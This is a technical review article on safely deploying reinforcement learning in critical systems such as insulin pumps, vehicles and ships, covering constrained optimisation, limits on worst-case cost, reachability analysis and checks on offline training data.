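# Safe deployment of reinforcement learning in critical systems

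## Why critical systems cannot learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by receiving a numerical score after each one. It suits problems where every decision changes the situation that comes next. In the method's basic form, the program starts with no knowledge of the task, tries actions more or less at random, and gradually favours those that score well. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to control robots, data-centre cooling, stratospheric balloons and the plasma in experimental fusion reactors.

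In a critical system, such as a vehicle, a chemical plant or a medical treatment, one bad decision can kill somebody or destroy equipment, so a controller should avoid trying actions just to see what happens. Most research on safe reinforcement learning aims to produce a good controller without those trials, or at least to limit the harm they do.

### An insulin pump as an example

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too small a dose leaves glucose high, which damages the heart, kidneys and blood vessels over the years, while too large a dose causes low glucose, or hypoglycaemia, which can immediately lead to a coma. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (Deng, Arao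 and colleagues, 2026) describes such an algorithm, built with reinforcement learning, and its design illustrates the standard vocabulary.

The *state* is the information the controller acts on, here the last five hourly glucose values. The *action* is the rate at which the pump infuses insulin. After each step, the controller receives a *reward*, a number that rates the result. Deng and colleagues set the target at 120 mg/dL. For a glucose level G between 80 and 180, they computed the reward as −((G − 120)/120)², so a reading of 150 gives about −0.06 and a reading of 180 gives −0.25. Any reading outside that range gives −10. A *policy* is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, here a month of dosing. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over an episode.

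Under this reward, glucose levels of 35, 79 and 181 all score −10, although only 35 is an emergency. Even if a designer graded the penalties more finely, training would still optimize a single total, in which enough good hours can offset a dangerous one.

### Keeping harm out of the reward

The usual answer is to record harm as a second number, the *cost*, and to put a limit on it. This gives the constrained Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The task is then:

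maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

The number b is the cost limit. If every hour below 70 mg/dL has a cost of 1 and every other hour has a cost of 0, then b = 2 allows an average of two low hours a month.

A limit on the expected number of low hours applies only to the average. If the limit is two a month, a policy that produces ninety-nine months with no low hours and one month with 200 meets it exactly. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that a limit on expected cumulative cost does not directly guarantee safety throughout a run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint, including some stricter than the expected total, which is one of the most popular.

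Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against enforcing a non-negotiable requirement by multiplying the cost by a fixed penalty λ and subtracting the result from the reward. The penalty sets how much harm is accepted in exchange for performance, and nobody knows in advance which value will produce an acceptable level of harm. In their illustration, a neural network had to have at least half its weights at zero, and finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs. They also object that penalties weaken accountability. An engineer who lowers λ seems to be doing routine tuning, whereas raising the limit b from two low hours to five is a visible change that a hospital can dispute.

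There is a mathematical difficulty as well, which Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the scalarization fallacy. Take a toy problem with one decision. An aggressive dose brings reward 1 and cost 1, a cautious dose brings 0 and 0, and the limit is b = 0.5. The best policy within the limit gives the aggressive dose half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. Now fold the cost into the reward, so that the aggressive dose is worth 1 − λ. With λ below 1 the best policy always gives the aggressive dose and runs at twice the limit. With λ above 1 it never does, and earns nothing. At exactly 1 every policy scores the same, including the unsafe ones. The general reason is that an ordinary decision problem always has a best policy without randomness, while a constrained one may need a random choice. (A clinician may well object to tossing a coin over a dose. That is a reason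 to doubt whether expected cost is the right limit, and it does nothing to rescue the fixed penalty.)

Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences. They also accept that in convex problems, where the trade-off curve has no dents, the correct coefficient recovers the constrained solution. They concede that a constraint which holds on the training data may fail on new data, and this is the larger worry for critical systems.

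### What happens when a policy breaks its limit

When a policy breaks its limit in a video game, it loses a life and the game restarts. Conventional reinforcement learning relies on a similar ability to recover. It assumes ergodicity, which means that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues note in their survey that many practical applications violate this assumption because the system cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action.

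Copying makes matters worse because one fault reaches every machine that runs the same software, whereas a human driver who misreads a road closure is only one driver. A June 2026 recall letter from the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026) covered 3,871 Waymo driving systems whose software might let a robotaxi enter a closed freeway construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that two more recalls in November covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. One was again over closed freeway lanes, and the other was over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Neither source attributes the faults to reinforcement learning, so the case illustrates only how widely a software fault can spread.

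A policy's own actions can also lead to states that nobody tested. Suppose a policy gives slightly too much insulin. An hour later, the patient's glucose is lower than it usually was in the training records, so the policy has less data to guide the next dose and is more likely to get it wrong, and the errors can compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this loop in robots that learn to imitate an expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) states formally that a policy's error when it acts on its own can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's states. Both papers concern imitation, but the same mechanism can affect any policy trained on states that someone else's actions produced. A good score on recorded cases is therefore weak evidence of how the policy will perform once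 it controls the pump.

### Risk during training and risk after deployment

A policy can cause harm while it is still learning (*training risk*) or once it is finished and in use (*deployment risk*). A method can remove one risk without changing the other, and published claims of safety often concern only one.

Online reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by acting on the real system, is risky during training. Deng and colleagues describe how a learning insulin controller might increase short-term reward by prescribing far too much insulin, putting the patient in hospital. A cost limit does not prevent this, because it applies to the intended final policy, and earlier attempts may exceed it many times. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, examine methods that reuse old experience to reduce the need for new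 trials. They attribute violations of the limit to exploration that ignores cost and to biased estimates of the total cost. Their algorithm controls the cost incurred while collecting data in simulated driving and navigation, but even a controlled cost may be too high when it measures injuries.

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains on a fixed set of records instead of live trials, so training exposes no patient to an untested dose. Each record holds a state, the action taken, the reward, the cost and the next state. The person or system that chose the actions, such as a clinician or an older controller, is called the *behaviour policy*.

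Training offline does not remove the risk at deployment. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi et al., 2025) reports that policies trained offline are often either unsafe or overly cautious. This happens because the records lack outcomes for some actions. If clinicians never gave more than one unit of insulin to a patient whose glucose was below 100, their records contain no outcome for three units in that state, which makes that dose an *out-of-distribution action*. Careful clinicians avoid the most dangerous doses, so their records contain the least evidence about them. The training algorithm can still estimate the value of such a dose by extrapolation, and because training favors actions with the highest estimates, it tends to select ones whose value is overestimated.

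More data helps, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Wei, 2026) calls it impractical to assume that a dataset covers everything. Recent methods allow for gaps in the data. The method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) met the cost limit on every task tested from a standard benchmark, but its policy still has to become more conservative during operation whenever it estimates that a violation is near.

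### Simulators and conventional controllers

Simulators, like offline learning, avoid live trials. A policy can learn by trial and error on a virtual patient, but it may not work as well on a real patient who differs from the virtual one. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how much differences between patients can matter. They trained policies with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, each policy on a single simulated patient, and then tested them on nine other simulated patients. The policies had to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80 per cent of the time and a clinical risk index below 5.

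Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patient, but all seven failed both on the unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to 74–78 per cent, and their risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm did badly on both the training and unseen patients. The test was deliberately hard, because the algorithms trained on one virtual patient, whereas a developer with a good simulator would use many, and because test episodes lasted seven days, compared with one in training. The study was also done entirely in simulation. Still, policies that met their limits in training broke them on other patients from the same simulator, and a real patient may differ more from the training patient than those did.

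The other alternative is to keep a conventional controller. In insulin delivery, a common choice is model predictive control, which uses an explicit model to predict glucose over the coming hours, picks the best sequence of doses and repeats the calculation at each step. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* attributes its wide use to its explicit objectives and constraints. For example, an engineer can write a maximum dosing rate directly into the problem. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, write that it also requires complex models, specialist knowledge and patients who can estimate the carbohydrate in each meal, and they combine it with a learned policy. Where a conventional controller already works within its limits, a learned policy has to beat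 it, and a small gain in average reward would hardly justify the switch.

### The four parts of a guarantee

Papers in this field often describe safety as "guaranteed". A guarantee is a proved statement, and a reader can judge it only after identifying what it covers, which event it rules out, with what probability, and under what assumptions.

A proof's coverage is its easiest property to misread. A proof may cover only the data, for example by showing that the recorded months stayed within the cost limit, which does not show that the new policy will. It may cover only the policy, for example by showing that a network never sets the pump above five units an hour, whatever its input. That does not show whether five units is too much for this patient. A hospital wants a guarantee that covers the policy together with its environment, so that glucose stays above 70 when this policy doses this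 patient. This guarantee is the hardest to obtain because it requires knowledge of the patient as well as the network.

Kwon and colleagues prove a statement of this last kind for a *shield*, a component that removes or replaces unsafe actions. Their shield predicts glucose for each candidate dose and permits the dose only if predicted glucose stays at or above 70 + ε. If, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction never exceeds the true value by more than ε at any time over the next H minutes, then true glucose stays at or above 70 over that period with probability at least 1 − α. They use a threshold of 80, which corresponds to ε = 10.

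The theorem covers only a fall in glucose below 70 within H minutes of a single permitted dose, so it does not guarantee a safe week. If H is two hours, a week contains 84 such windows. If α is 0.01 and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure that week is about 57 per cent. The running system also departs from the theorem, because the shield makes a flagged dose less likely without ruling it out, and suspends its predictions while glucose is between 60 and 80, where they proved too sensitive to noise.

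Many guarantees are based on samples and carry a further probability, δ, which is the allowed chance that the guarantee is wrong because the sample was misleading. The *confidence level* is 1 − δ. If engineers run a policy for 1,000 independent episodes and see no violation, they can state with δ = 0.05 that violations occur in at most 0.3 per cent of episodes, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing none would be less than 5 per cent. With δ = 0.001, the same episodes support a bound of only 0.7 per cent. The 0.3 per cent refers to harm to patients, while the 5 per cent refers to how often the procedure of testing and calculating may yield a false bound. No finite number of episodes can reduce that second probability to zero for any useful bound.

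These guarantees apply only to systems that meet their assumptions. Wachi and colleagues offer safety "with high probability" from learning through to operation, but their theory assumes, among other things, that each action's outcome is nearly deterministic and that the recorded data cover the reward and cost the policy aims for. Wang and Zhang prove that their method can identify states from which a policy can stay safe indefinitely, provided that transitions are fully deterministic and estimation errors stay within set bounds. An insulin controller that receives only glucose readings does not meet the determinism conditions, because the same dose at the same readings acts differently after a meal than after a run.

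## Choosing the safety constraint and its limit

A designer who wants a safe policy first has to decide which harm to limit and how much of it to accept. The constrained Markov decision process limits the expected total cost, but the designer can limit the same recorded costs in other ways. The choice of constraint matters most when a harm is rare and severe.

### Four kinds of limit

Write C for the total cost of one episode and c_t for the cost at step t, with b again as the cost limit. In this notation, the standard limit on *expected cost* is:

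E[C] ≤ b

A limit on the *probability of violation* instead restricts how often an episode may exceed b. The designer chooses ε, the largest acceptable share of such episodes:

P(C > b) ≤ ε

A limit on *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, applies to the average cost of the worst episodes. If α is the fraction of episodes that count as the worst, the constraint is:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ b, where CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / α }

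The best η is the cost that separates the worst fraction from the rest, and the second term adds the average excess above it. (Some papers write α for the other part of the distribution, so that "CVaR at 0.9" means the average over the worst 10 per cent.)

The strictest constraint is a *ban* on violation in every state that the policy visits:

c_t = 0 at every step, with probability 1

Two hypothetical policies show how these limits differ. Policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and zero otherwise. Suppose b is 5, and ε and α are both 1 per cent.

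| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost at most 5 | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| Probability of exceeding 5 at most 1% | 0, passes | 0.1%, passes |
| Average of the worst 1% at most 5 | 1, passes | 100, fails |
| No cost at any step | fails | fails |

In 1,000 episodes of policy B, the worst 1 per cent are ten episodes. One has a cost of 1,000 and the other nine have a cost of 0, so their average cost is 100.

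A smaller ε, say 0.01 per cent, would make the probability limit reject B, but no choice of ε makes that limit account for severity. If B's accident cost a million, its probability would still be 0.1 per cent, while B's CVaR would rise to 100,000. CVaR can also be set badly. Over the worst 20 per cent of episodes, B's average cost is exactly 5, so B passes. The ban rejects even policy A, whose cost of 1 may be trivial, so it makes sense only when the cost records only events that must never happen.

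Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that any policy within a CVaR limit also meets the probability limit with the same b and the same fraction. If the worst 1 per cent of episodes have an average cost of no more than 5, the mildest of them cannot have a cost above 5. The reverse does not hold, because Policy B meets the probability limit but exceeds the CVaR limit.

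### Enforcing a limit on the worst episodes

Policies like B do result from real algorithms. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained policies with five standard algorithms that limit expected cost, using simulated tasks in which a robot moves among hazards. The limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes. These averages ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

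Most of those policies had also broken the limit on the mean, so they are evidence of failed training more than of a badly chosen constraint. A few policies that met the limit are clearer evidence against the constraint. Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19 on a navigation task, but an average of 139 over its worst tenth. A method that Tetteh and Fleming assembled themselves had a mean of 20 on a pushing task and a worst-tenth average of 204. Both policies also earned little or no reward, so they did not even gain performance in exchange for the harm.

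Tetteh and Fleming tried to constrain the worst episodes directly, using four families of stricter methods in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks, but failed. As the methods penalised cost more heavily, reward fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept that average under 25 and still earned high reward. In single runs, even ordinary expected-cost methods managed this when given a lower limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control of the worst episodes depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. But all the successes were on running tasks and all the failures on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two may be responsible. Whatever the cause, a designer who sets a CVaR limit may find that no available algorithm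 can meet it and still perform the task.

Estimation is a further difficulty. With α at 1 per cent, only one episode in a hundred contributes to the average, and Tangri and Calliess show that estimates of both CVaR and the violation probability become unstable as the allowed fraction shrinks. Their alternative uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost over all episodes. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with that mean and variance, provided μ is below b:

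P(C ≥ b) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (b − μ)²)

Their algorithm keeps the right-hand side at or below ε. Policy A has no variance, so its bound is zero. Policy B has a variance of 999, so its bound is 999/1,015, or about 98 per cent, although the true probability is 0.1 per cent. The method would therefore reject B, along with many policies that do meet the probability limit. In three simulated environments, it was the only method tested that reliably kept to the limit during training. However, it has to estimate the variance from episodes, and a sample in which B has no accident gives an estimate of zero.

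Other researchers try to get more information out of milder events. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from fairly large losses to very large ones. This can help with floods or market losses, where sizes vary continuously, but policy B has no moderate losses to extrapolate from. A designer can sometimes create moderate losses. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the cost has two thresholds, so that the robot receives a warning signal before it collides. Near misses are much more common than collisions, and a policy can learn from them as long as both have the same causes.

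### States from which harm is unavoidable

A ban on violations has to restrict the system's actions before a violation becomes unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, cannot steer around it, and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. At 35 m from the wall, a crash is already unavoidable, but the car has touched nothing and recorded no cost. Even under full braking, the cost stays at zero for another 2.6 seconds, until the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

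Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, identifies such states. It uses a function h(s) that is positive when state s violates the constraint and zero or negative when it does not. The *reachability value* of a state is the worst future violation under the policy that makes this worst violation as small as possible:

V*(s) = min over policies π of max over future times t of h(s_t)

A *feasible state* is one with V*(s) ≤ 0, meaning that some policy can avoid every future violation. For the car, let h be how many metres its front is past the wall, with negative values before the wall, and suppose that the car could pass through it. At 35 m from the wall, h is −35. Even full braking, the best policy, needs 40 m to stop the car, so V* is +5 and the state is infeasible. At 45 m, V* is −5 and the car can still stop in time. To enforce the ban, a controller must block any action that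 leads out of the feasible states, even though the cost at that moment is zero.

In an infeasible state, every policy breaks the ban, so the ban gives no basis for choosing between them. Keswani and colleagues therefore use two objectives. In feasible states, the policy maximises reward while avoiding all future violations, and in infeasible states it ignores reward and minimises the violation. For the car, this means braking anyway and hitting the wall at 7 m/s instead of 20. However, Keswani and colleagues give every state with a positive cost the same value of h, so the two crashes would count as equally severe. A designer who cares about impact speed has to make h depend on it.

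The boundary between feasible and infeasible states also depends on the model. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 80 m to stop, and a controller designed for 40 m will treat some infeasible states as feasible. If there is any chance that the brakes fail completely, a crash is possible from every state in which the car is moving toward the wall, so a strict ban on crashes makes all of those states infeasible. The designer then has to assume a minimum braking force or accept some probability of violation. When there is no formula for V*, an algorithm can estimate it from recorded data, but this introduces estimation errors.

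The medical counterpart is the *dead-end*, a state from which death is unavoidable whatever the treatment. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for dead-ends in intensive-care records by estimating the full range of outcomes for each treatment and applying CVaR to the bad end. Their method raised warnings 10 hours earlier on average than an older one that used only the expected outcome. A warning is useful to a doctor, but it does not prove that the state was infeasible, because hospital records cannot establish that no treatment would have saved the patient in the way that physics establishes the car's stopping distance.

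### From a tolerable accident rate to a limit

Regulators and operators usually think in accidents per hour or per kilometre, but the algorithm needs a cost limit per episode. Suppose the operator of a delivery fleet will tolerate one collision in 10 million kilometres, and each episode is a 10 km trip. The limit is then one collision in a million trips. The designer sets the cost to 1 at any step with a collision and 0 otherwise, and requires the expected total cost per episode, E[C], to be at most 0.000001.

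This works because the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, as Wachi and colleagues show in their survey. This follows from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The operator can use the same inequality to divide the total between hazards, for example 0.0000001 for collisions with pedestrians and 0.0000009 for all other hazards.

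The converted limit can be much stricter than intended. If the software records a single collision at 20 consecutive steps, the limit permits only one collision in 20 million trips. The expected cost equals the probability of a collision if only the first step of a collision is counted and the episode ends there.

Discounting causes the opposite error, which is easier to overlook. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts as 0.0066 of a collision at step 0. A discounted limit of one in a million would allow collisions at step 500 about 150 times as often as the operator intended. Tetteh and Fleming measured undiscounted totals, but the algorithms they tested learned their cost estimates from discounted ones, so a designer should check which total an algorithm limits.

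Benchmark limits are not derived this way. The limit of 25 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests allows an average of 25 recorded violations per episode, which nobody would choose for real collisions. Meeting it shows only that an algorithm can keep average violations within a set limit. Confirming a limit of one in a million would take far more episodes than any of these tests included.

### Several constraints in order of priority

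A real system usually has several harms to limit, and the limits can conflict. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, rank the harms. If crashes rank above speeding, their method first minimises the expected crash cost and retains every policy that meets the crash limit. Among these, it minimises the speeding cost and retains every policy that meets the speeding limit. It then maximises reward over the remaining policies. The method works entirely from recorded data and keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy throughout.

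If some policies can meet both limits, the same policies are acceptable whichever limit ranks first. The ranking matters when no policy can meet both. The method then enforces the crash limit and reduces speeding only as far as that limit allows.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated driving task. Training brought the crash cost within its limit, then the speeding cost, and then raised the reward while both costs stayed within their limits. When they reversed the ranking, the speeding cost came within its limit first. For comparison, they trained an ordinary offline algorithm on the reward minus a weighted sum of the two costs, with a weight of 1 on speeding and between 10 and 5,000 on crashes. No weighting produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce crashes. These results come from one task in one simulator, but they fit the earlier argument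 against fixed penalties.

Each limit in LexiSafe still applies to expected cost, so policy B could pass the crash limit no matter how highly crashes are ranked. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy can exceed its limit at the end of the safety stage, assuming that the data cover the relevant states and actions. The reward stage then retrains the same network, using adjustable penalties to hold the costs down, but the bound does not cover the resulting policy.

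### A limit that changes during operation

A limit on total cost does not specify how much cost a policy may incur at any given step. Wachi and colleagues show that keeping the total within a budget b in every episode is equivalent to requiring that the cost of each step not exceed what remains of the budget. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) extend this idea to limits on expected cost and call the result budget-conditioned reachability.

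The policy takes the state s and the current budget δ as inputs. Let Q_C(s, a) be the smallest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s when its first action is a. The policy may choose an action only if Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ, so fewer actions qualify as the budget shrinks.

In a system without randomness, the controller can simply subtract each cost from the budget. With randomness, subtraction breaks down, as an action like policy B's shows. The budget is 5, and the action has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a state where a cost of 1,000 is unavoidable, with no cost otherwise. Its expected cost is 1, so the policy may choose it. If the bad outcome occurs, the budget is still 5, every available action has an expected cost of 1,000, and the rule permits none of them. Brahmanage and Kumar replace subtraction with a different update, which without discounting is:

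new δ = V_C(new state) + δ − Q_C(s, a)

After the bad outcome, the new budget is 1,000 + 5 − 1 = 1,004. After the good one, it is 0 + 5 − 1 = 4. The expected budget over both outcomes is still 5, and some action is always available. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every policy that follows this rule meets the limit on expected discounted cost if the limit is achievable and V_C and Q_C are exact. In practice, an algorithm has to estimate V_C and Q_C from data.

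The same arithmetic shows that the proof offers little protection against catastrophes. The rule allows the gamble and, after the accident, raises the budget to cover the damage, so the word "budget" is misleading.

On a standard set of 38 simulated tasks, the method's average cost was within the limit on all 38. However, individual results varied widely on some tasks. On one navigation task, the mean was 0.79 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results were well over the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a policy to steer ships, using about two years of vessel-tracking data from the Singapore Strait, and tested it in a simulator. The policy came within 555 m of another vessel in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for the human captains, and reached its destination in 88 per cent of cases. Three competing methods had fewer close encounters but reached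 the destination in at most 73 per cent of cases. The other ships in the simulator followed their recorded routes and, unlike real ships, could not react.

One trained policy works with any budget, so an operator could tighten the limit in fog or heavy traffic without retraining. This advantage has little to do with the proof.

### When a limit on expected cost is enough

Expected cost is appealing largely because it is mathematically convenient. Expected costs add up over steps as expected rewards do, so an algorithm can estimate both with the same methods and combine them in one calculation. Many well-known algorithms and software packages use this constraint, and Wachi and colleagues give this convenience as one reason for its popularity. Every episode also contributes to an expected-cost estimate, whereas a CVaR estimate depends on a few bad ones.

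For some harms, the average is the right thing to limit. A plant that wastes 1 kWh a day for 1,000 days loses as much energy as one that wastes 1,000 kWh in a single day. Bearing wear adds up in the same way, as long as no single episode wears the bearing through. If the cost measures harms like these, policies A and B are equally good, and a constraint that rejects B may reduce reward without reducing harm.

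Catastrophic events do not average out in this way, because a reactor that has exploded has no further runs. *SteinGate* (2026) therefore limits the expected value of a function of the total cost, and the designer can choose a function that gives large totals more weight. If the function is the square of the total cost, for example, policy A would score 1 and policy B 1,000.

Expected cost also averages over starting states, which in medicine represent different patients. A policy can therefore stay within its limit while repeatedly harming the same few patients.

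An ordinary expected-cost constraint can still reject B if B's accident has its own cost. If that cost is 1 when the accident happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of the accident, as Tangri and Calliess write out, and a limit of one in 10,000 rules B out. The mistake, then, seems to have been adding catastrophes and minor harms into a single total and choosing a limit that suited the minor ones. Separate costs are an easy improvement, but the new cost is zero in 999 episodes out of 1,000, so a learning algorithm has very little to learn from, and the accidents that matter most may be much rarer than B's.

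For accidents that a model can predict, a ban based on feasible states gives a signal long before the accident happens. But the ban must hold with certainty, and Wachi and colleagues point out that such constraints usually reduce the reward. A designer can limit this loss by reserving the ban for the worst events. For an insulin pump, this could mean a monthly limit on mildly low readings and a ban on any dose after which glucose might fall far enough to cause a coma.

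## Checking whether recorded data can support a safe policy

Offline training can use only what the records contain, so an engineer should examine them before choosing an algorithm. The engineer should find out which states and actions the records cover, whether they contain any violations, where the cost labels came from, and whether the people who made the recorded decisions relied on information missing from the records.

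### Coverage of states and actions

Write d_μ(s, a) for the share of the records that pair state s with action a, and d_π(s, a) for how often a new policy π would produce the same pair. The records cover π if the ratio of the two stays below some constant C:

d_π(s, a) / d_μ(s, a) ≤ C for every s and a

If π takes an out-of-distribution action, the ratio is very large or infinite. Some theorems require the ratio to be bounded for every possible policy. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, calls this condition difficult to satisfy. Data spread evenly over all states and actions would satisfy it, but collecting such data from patients would mean giving them random doses. Other theorems require the bound only for the policy that the algorithm is trying to find, which is enough for only some classes of problem.

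Nobody knows that policy before training, so *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends estimating the ratio for a candidate policy. The engineer runs the candidate in a model learned from the records, then trains a classifier to tell the candidate's state-action pairs from the recorded ones. If both samples are the same size and the classifier gives a pair a probability p of coming from the candidate, the ratio for that pair is about p/(1 − p). Using the ratios as weights w on the records gives an effective sample size:

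ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records of one state, clinicians gave three units of insulin in 500 of them, and the candidate policy always gives three. Those 500 records each have a weight of 20 and the other 95 per cent have a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is (500 × 20)² / (500 × 20²) = 500.

A large effective sample size over all states can still leave out the states that matter most. For example, a total of 5,000 may include no patient whose glucose was below 80. *PAC Guarantees* therefore also recommends mapping the states that each policy visits. If there are large gaps in the regions that matter for reward, a cautious algorithm will be too conservative, or nobody should try to improve on the current policy. The same map would be useful for states close to a violation.

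*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cruder check, the average distance from a proposed action to the nearest recorded actions. The textbook advises taking the state into account on real systems. For example, three units may be a common dose after meals but never appear in records with glucose below 100. Comparing that dose with all recorded doses, regardless of glucose, would make it look familiar even when glucose is below 100.

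Data recorded from good decisions can still have poor coverage. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained factory-scheduling policies on several kinds of dataset, including random schedules. The data from a few fixed dispatching rules had the narrowest coverage, and broad coverage seemed to matter more for the results than dense data around good schedules. Random schedules can be generated safely on a computer, but most critical systems have only data with narrow coverage.

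### Violations in the records

The engineer should then count the violations for each type of cost and find out why episodes ended. A robot's log may contain no collisions because an operator stopped the robot whenever it came close to colliding. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that the last recorded state in such an episode is safe only because the operator intervened. If the log omits the intervention, the robot's movement toward the collision looks harmless.

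### Where the cost labels came from

A benchmark supplies a cost for every step, but in a real system the cost has to come from a person, a sensor or a written rule, any of which can miss violations. An hourly glucose record misses any low that starts and ends between two readings. Xue and colleagues had a similar problem with Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with a speed limit. A violation depends on the robot's speed during a step, but the record holds only its speed at the end. A rule that flagged recorded speeds above 95 per cent of the limit missed two of 100 known violations, and lowering the threshold to 90 per cent still missed one.

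Experts can sometimes behave safely without being able to state the constraint they follow. For such cases, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train policies from safe demonstrations with no recorded cost signal. Their algorithm estimates how likely it is that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones and treats unlikely states as possibly unsafe, so it also flags harmless states that are merely unusual. They show that multiplying these estimates across a whole run is too strict a test, since 1,000 steps that each score 0.99 give a product of 0.00004. The algorithm therefore judges each step separately. It also learns from live interaction, which rules it out where trial and error is dangerous.

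### Hidden factors behind the recorded decisions

Suppose clinicians treat many patients with a glucose level of 150. They give three units of insulin to patients who are about to eat and one unit to the others, and both groups do well. If the records include glucose and dose but not meals, three units at 150 looks safe for anyone. A policy trained on these records may give three units to a patient who is not about to eat, causing their glucose to fall too low.

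The coverage checks do not catch this error, because the records contain many patients with a glucose of 150 who received three units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists hidden confounders and changes in the data as likely causes when a policy works on a benchmark but fails in a real system. The engineer cannot recover the missing meals from glucose and dose alone, and so has to ask the clinicians what else they considered when choosing doses. Records of sepsis treatment have the same problem, since doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively.

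### Too many violations, or none

*OASIS* (2024) calls a dataset "tempting" if the behaviour policy had a higher reward and a higher cost than the best policy within the cost limit, and "conservative" if both were lower. Offline algorithms usually keep a new policy close to the recorded behaviour to avoid out-of-distribution actions. With tempting data, the new policy therefore copies the violations, and with conservative data, it earns less reward than it could within the limit.

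In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) measured the effect of tempting data on fifteen simulated tasks from a standard benchmark, with limits of 20 or 25 per episode. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions. Policies trained on all the records broke the limit on thirteen tasks, and policies trained on only the highest-reward episodes broke it on all fifteen.

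Each dataset included some safe episodes, but a policy that copies the overall mix of actions can still commit violations in most episodes. In a simplified example from Haroon and Fleming, 20 per cent of episodes come from an expert who always takes the safe action, and the rest come from a policy that takes it 70 per cent of the time. The safe action therefore makes up 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76 per cent of the records at each step. A policy that takes the safe action at that rate completes ten steps without a violation only 0.76¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, of the time. If the engineer first discards every episode with a violation, the copied policy always takes the safe action.

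Removing all violations from the data does not ensure a safe policy. Xue and colleagues deleted every unsafe record before training on 17 simulated tasks. Policies trained by behaviour cloning then exceeded the cost limit on all 17, with an average normalised cost of 4.4. Some of the remaining states were still safe but infeasible, like the car 35 m from the wall that needs 40 m to stop. Without records of the crashes, an algorithm cannot learn that these states lead to them.

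### Generating costs from a written description

Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, uses a written description of the constraint and a learned model of the system to make up for violations missing from the recorded data. A language model turns the description, for example that coming within 0.3 m of a hazard is unsafe, into a program that labels each state as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to be stricter than the description.

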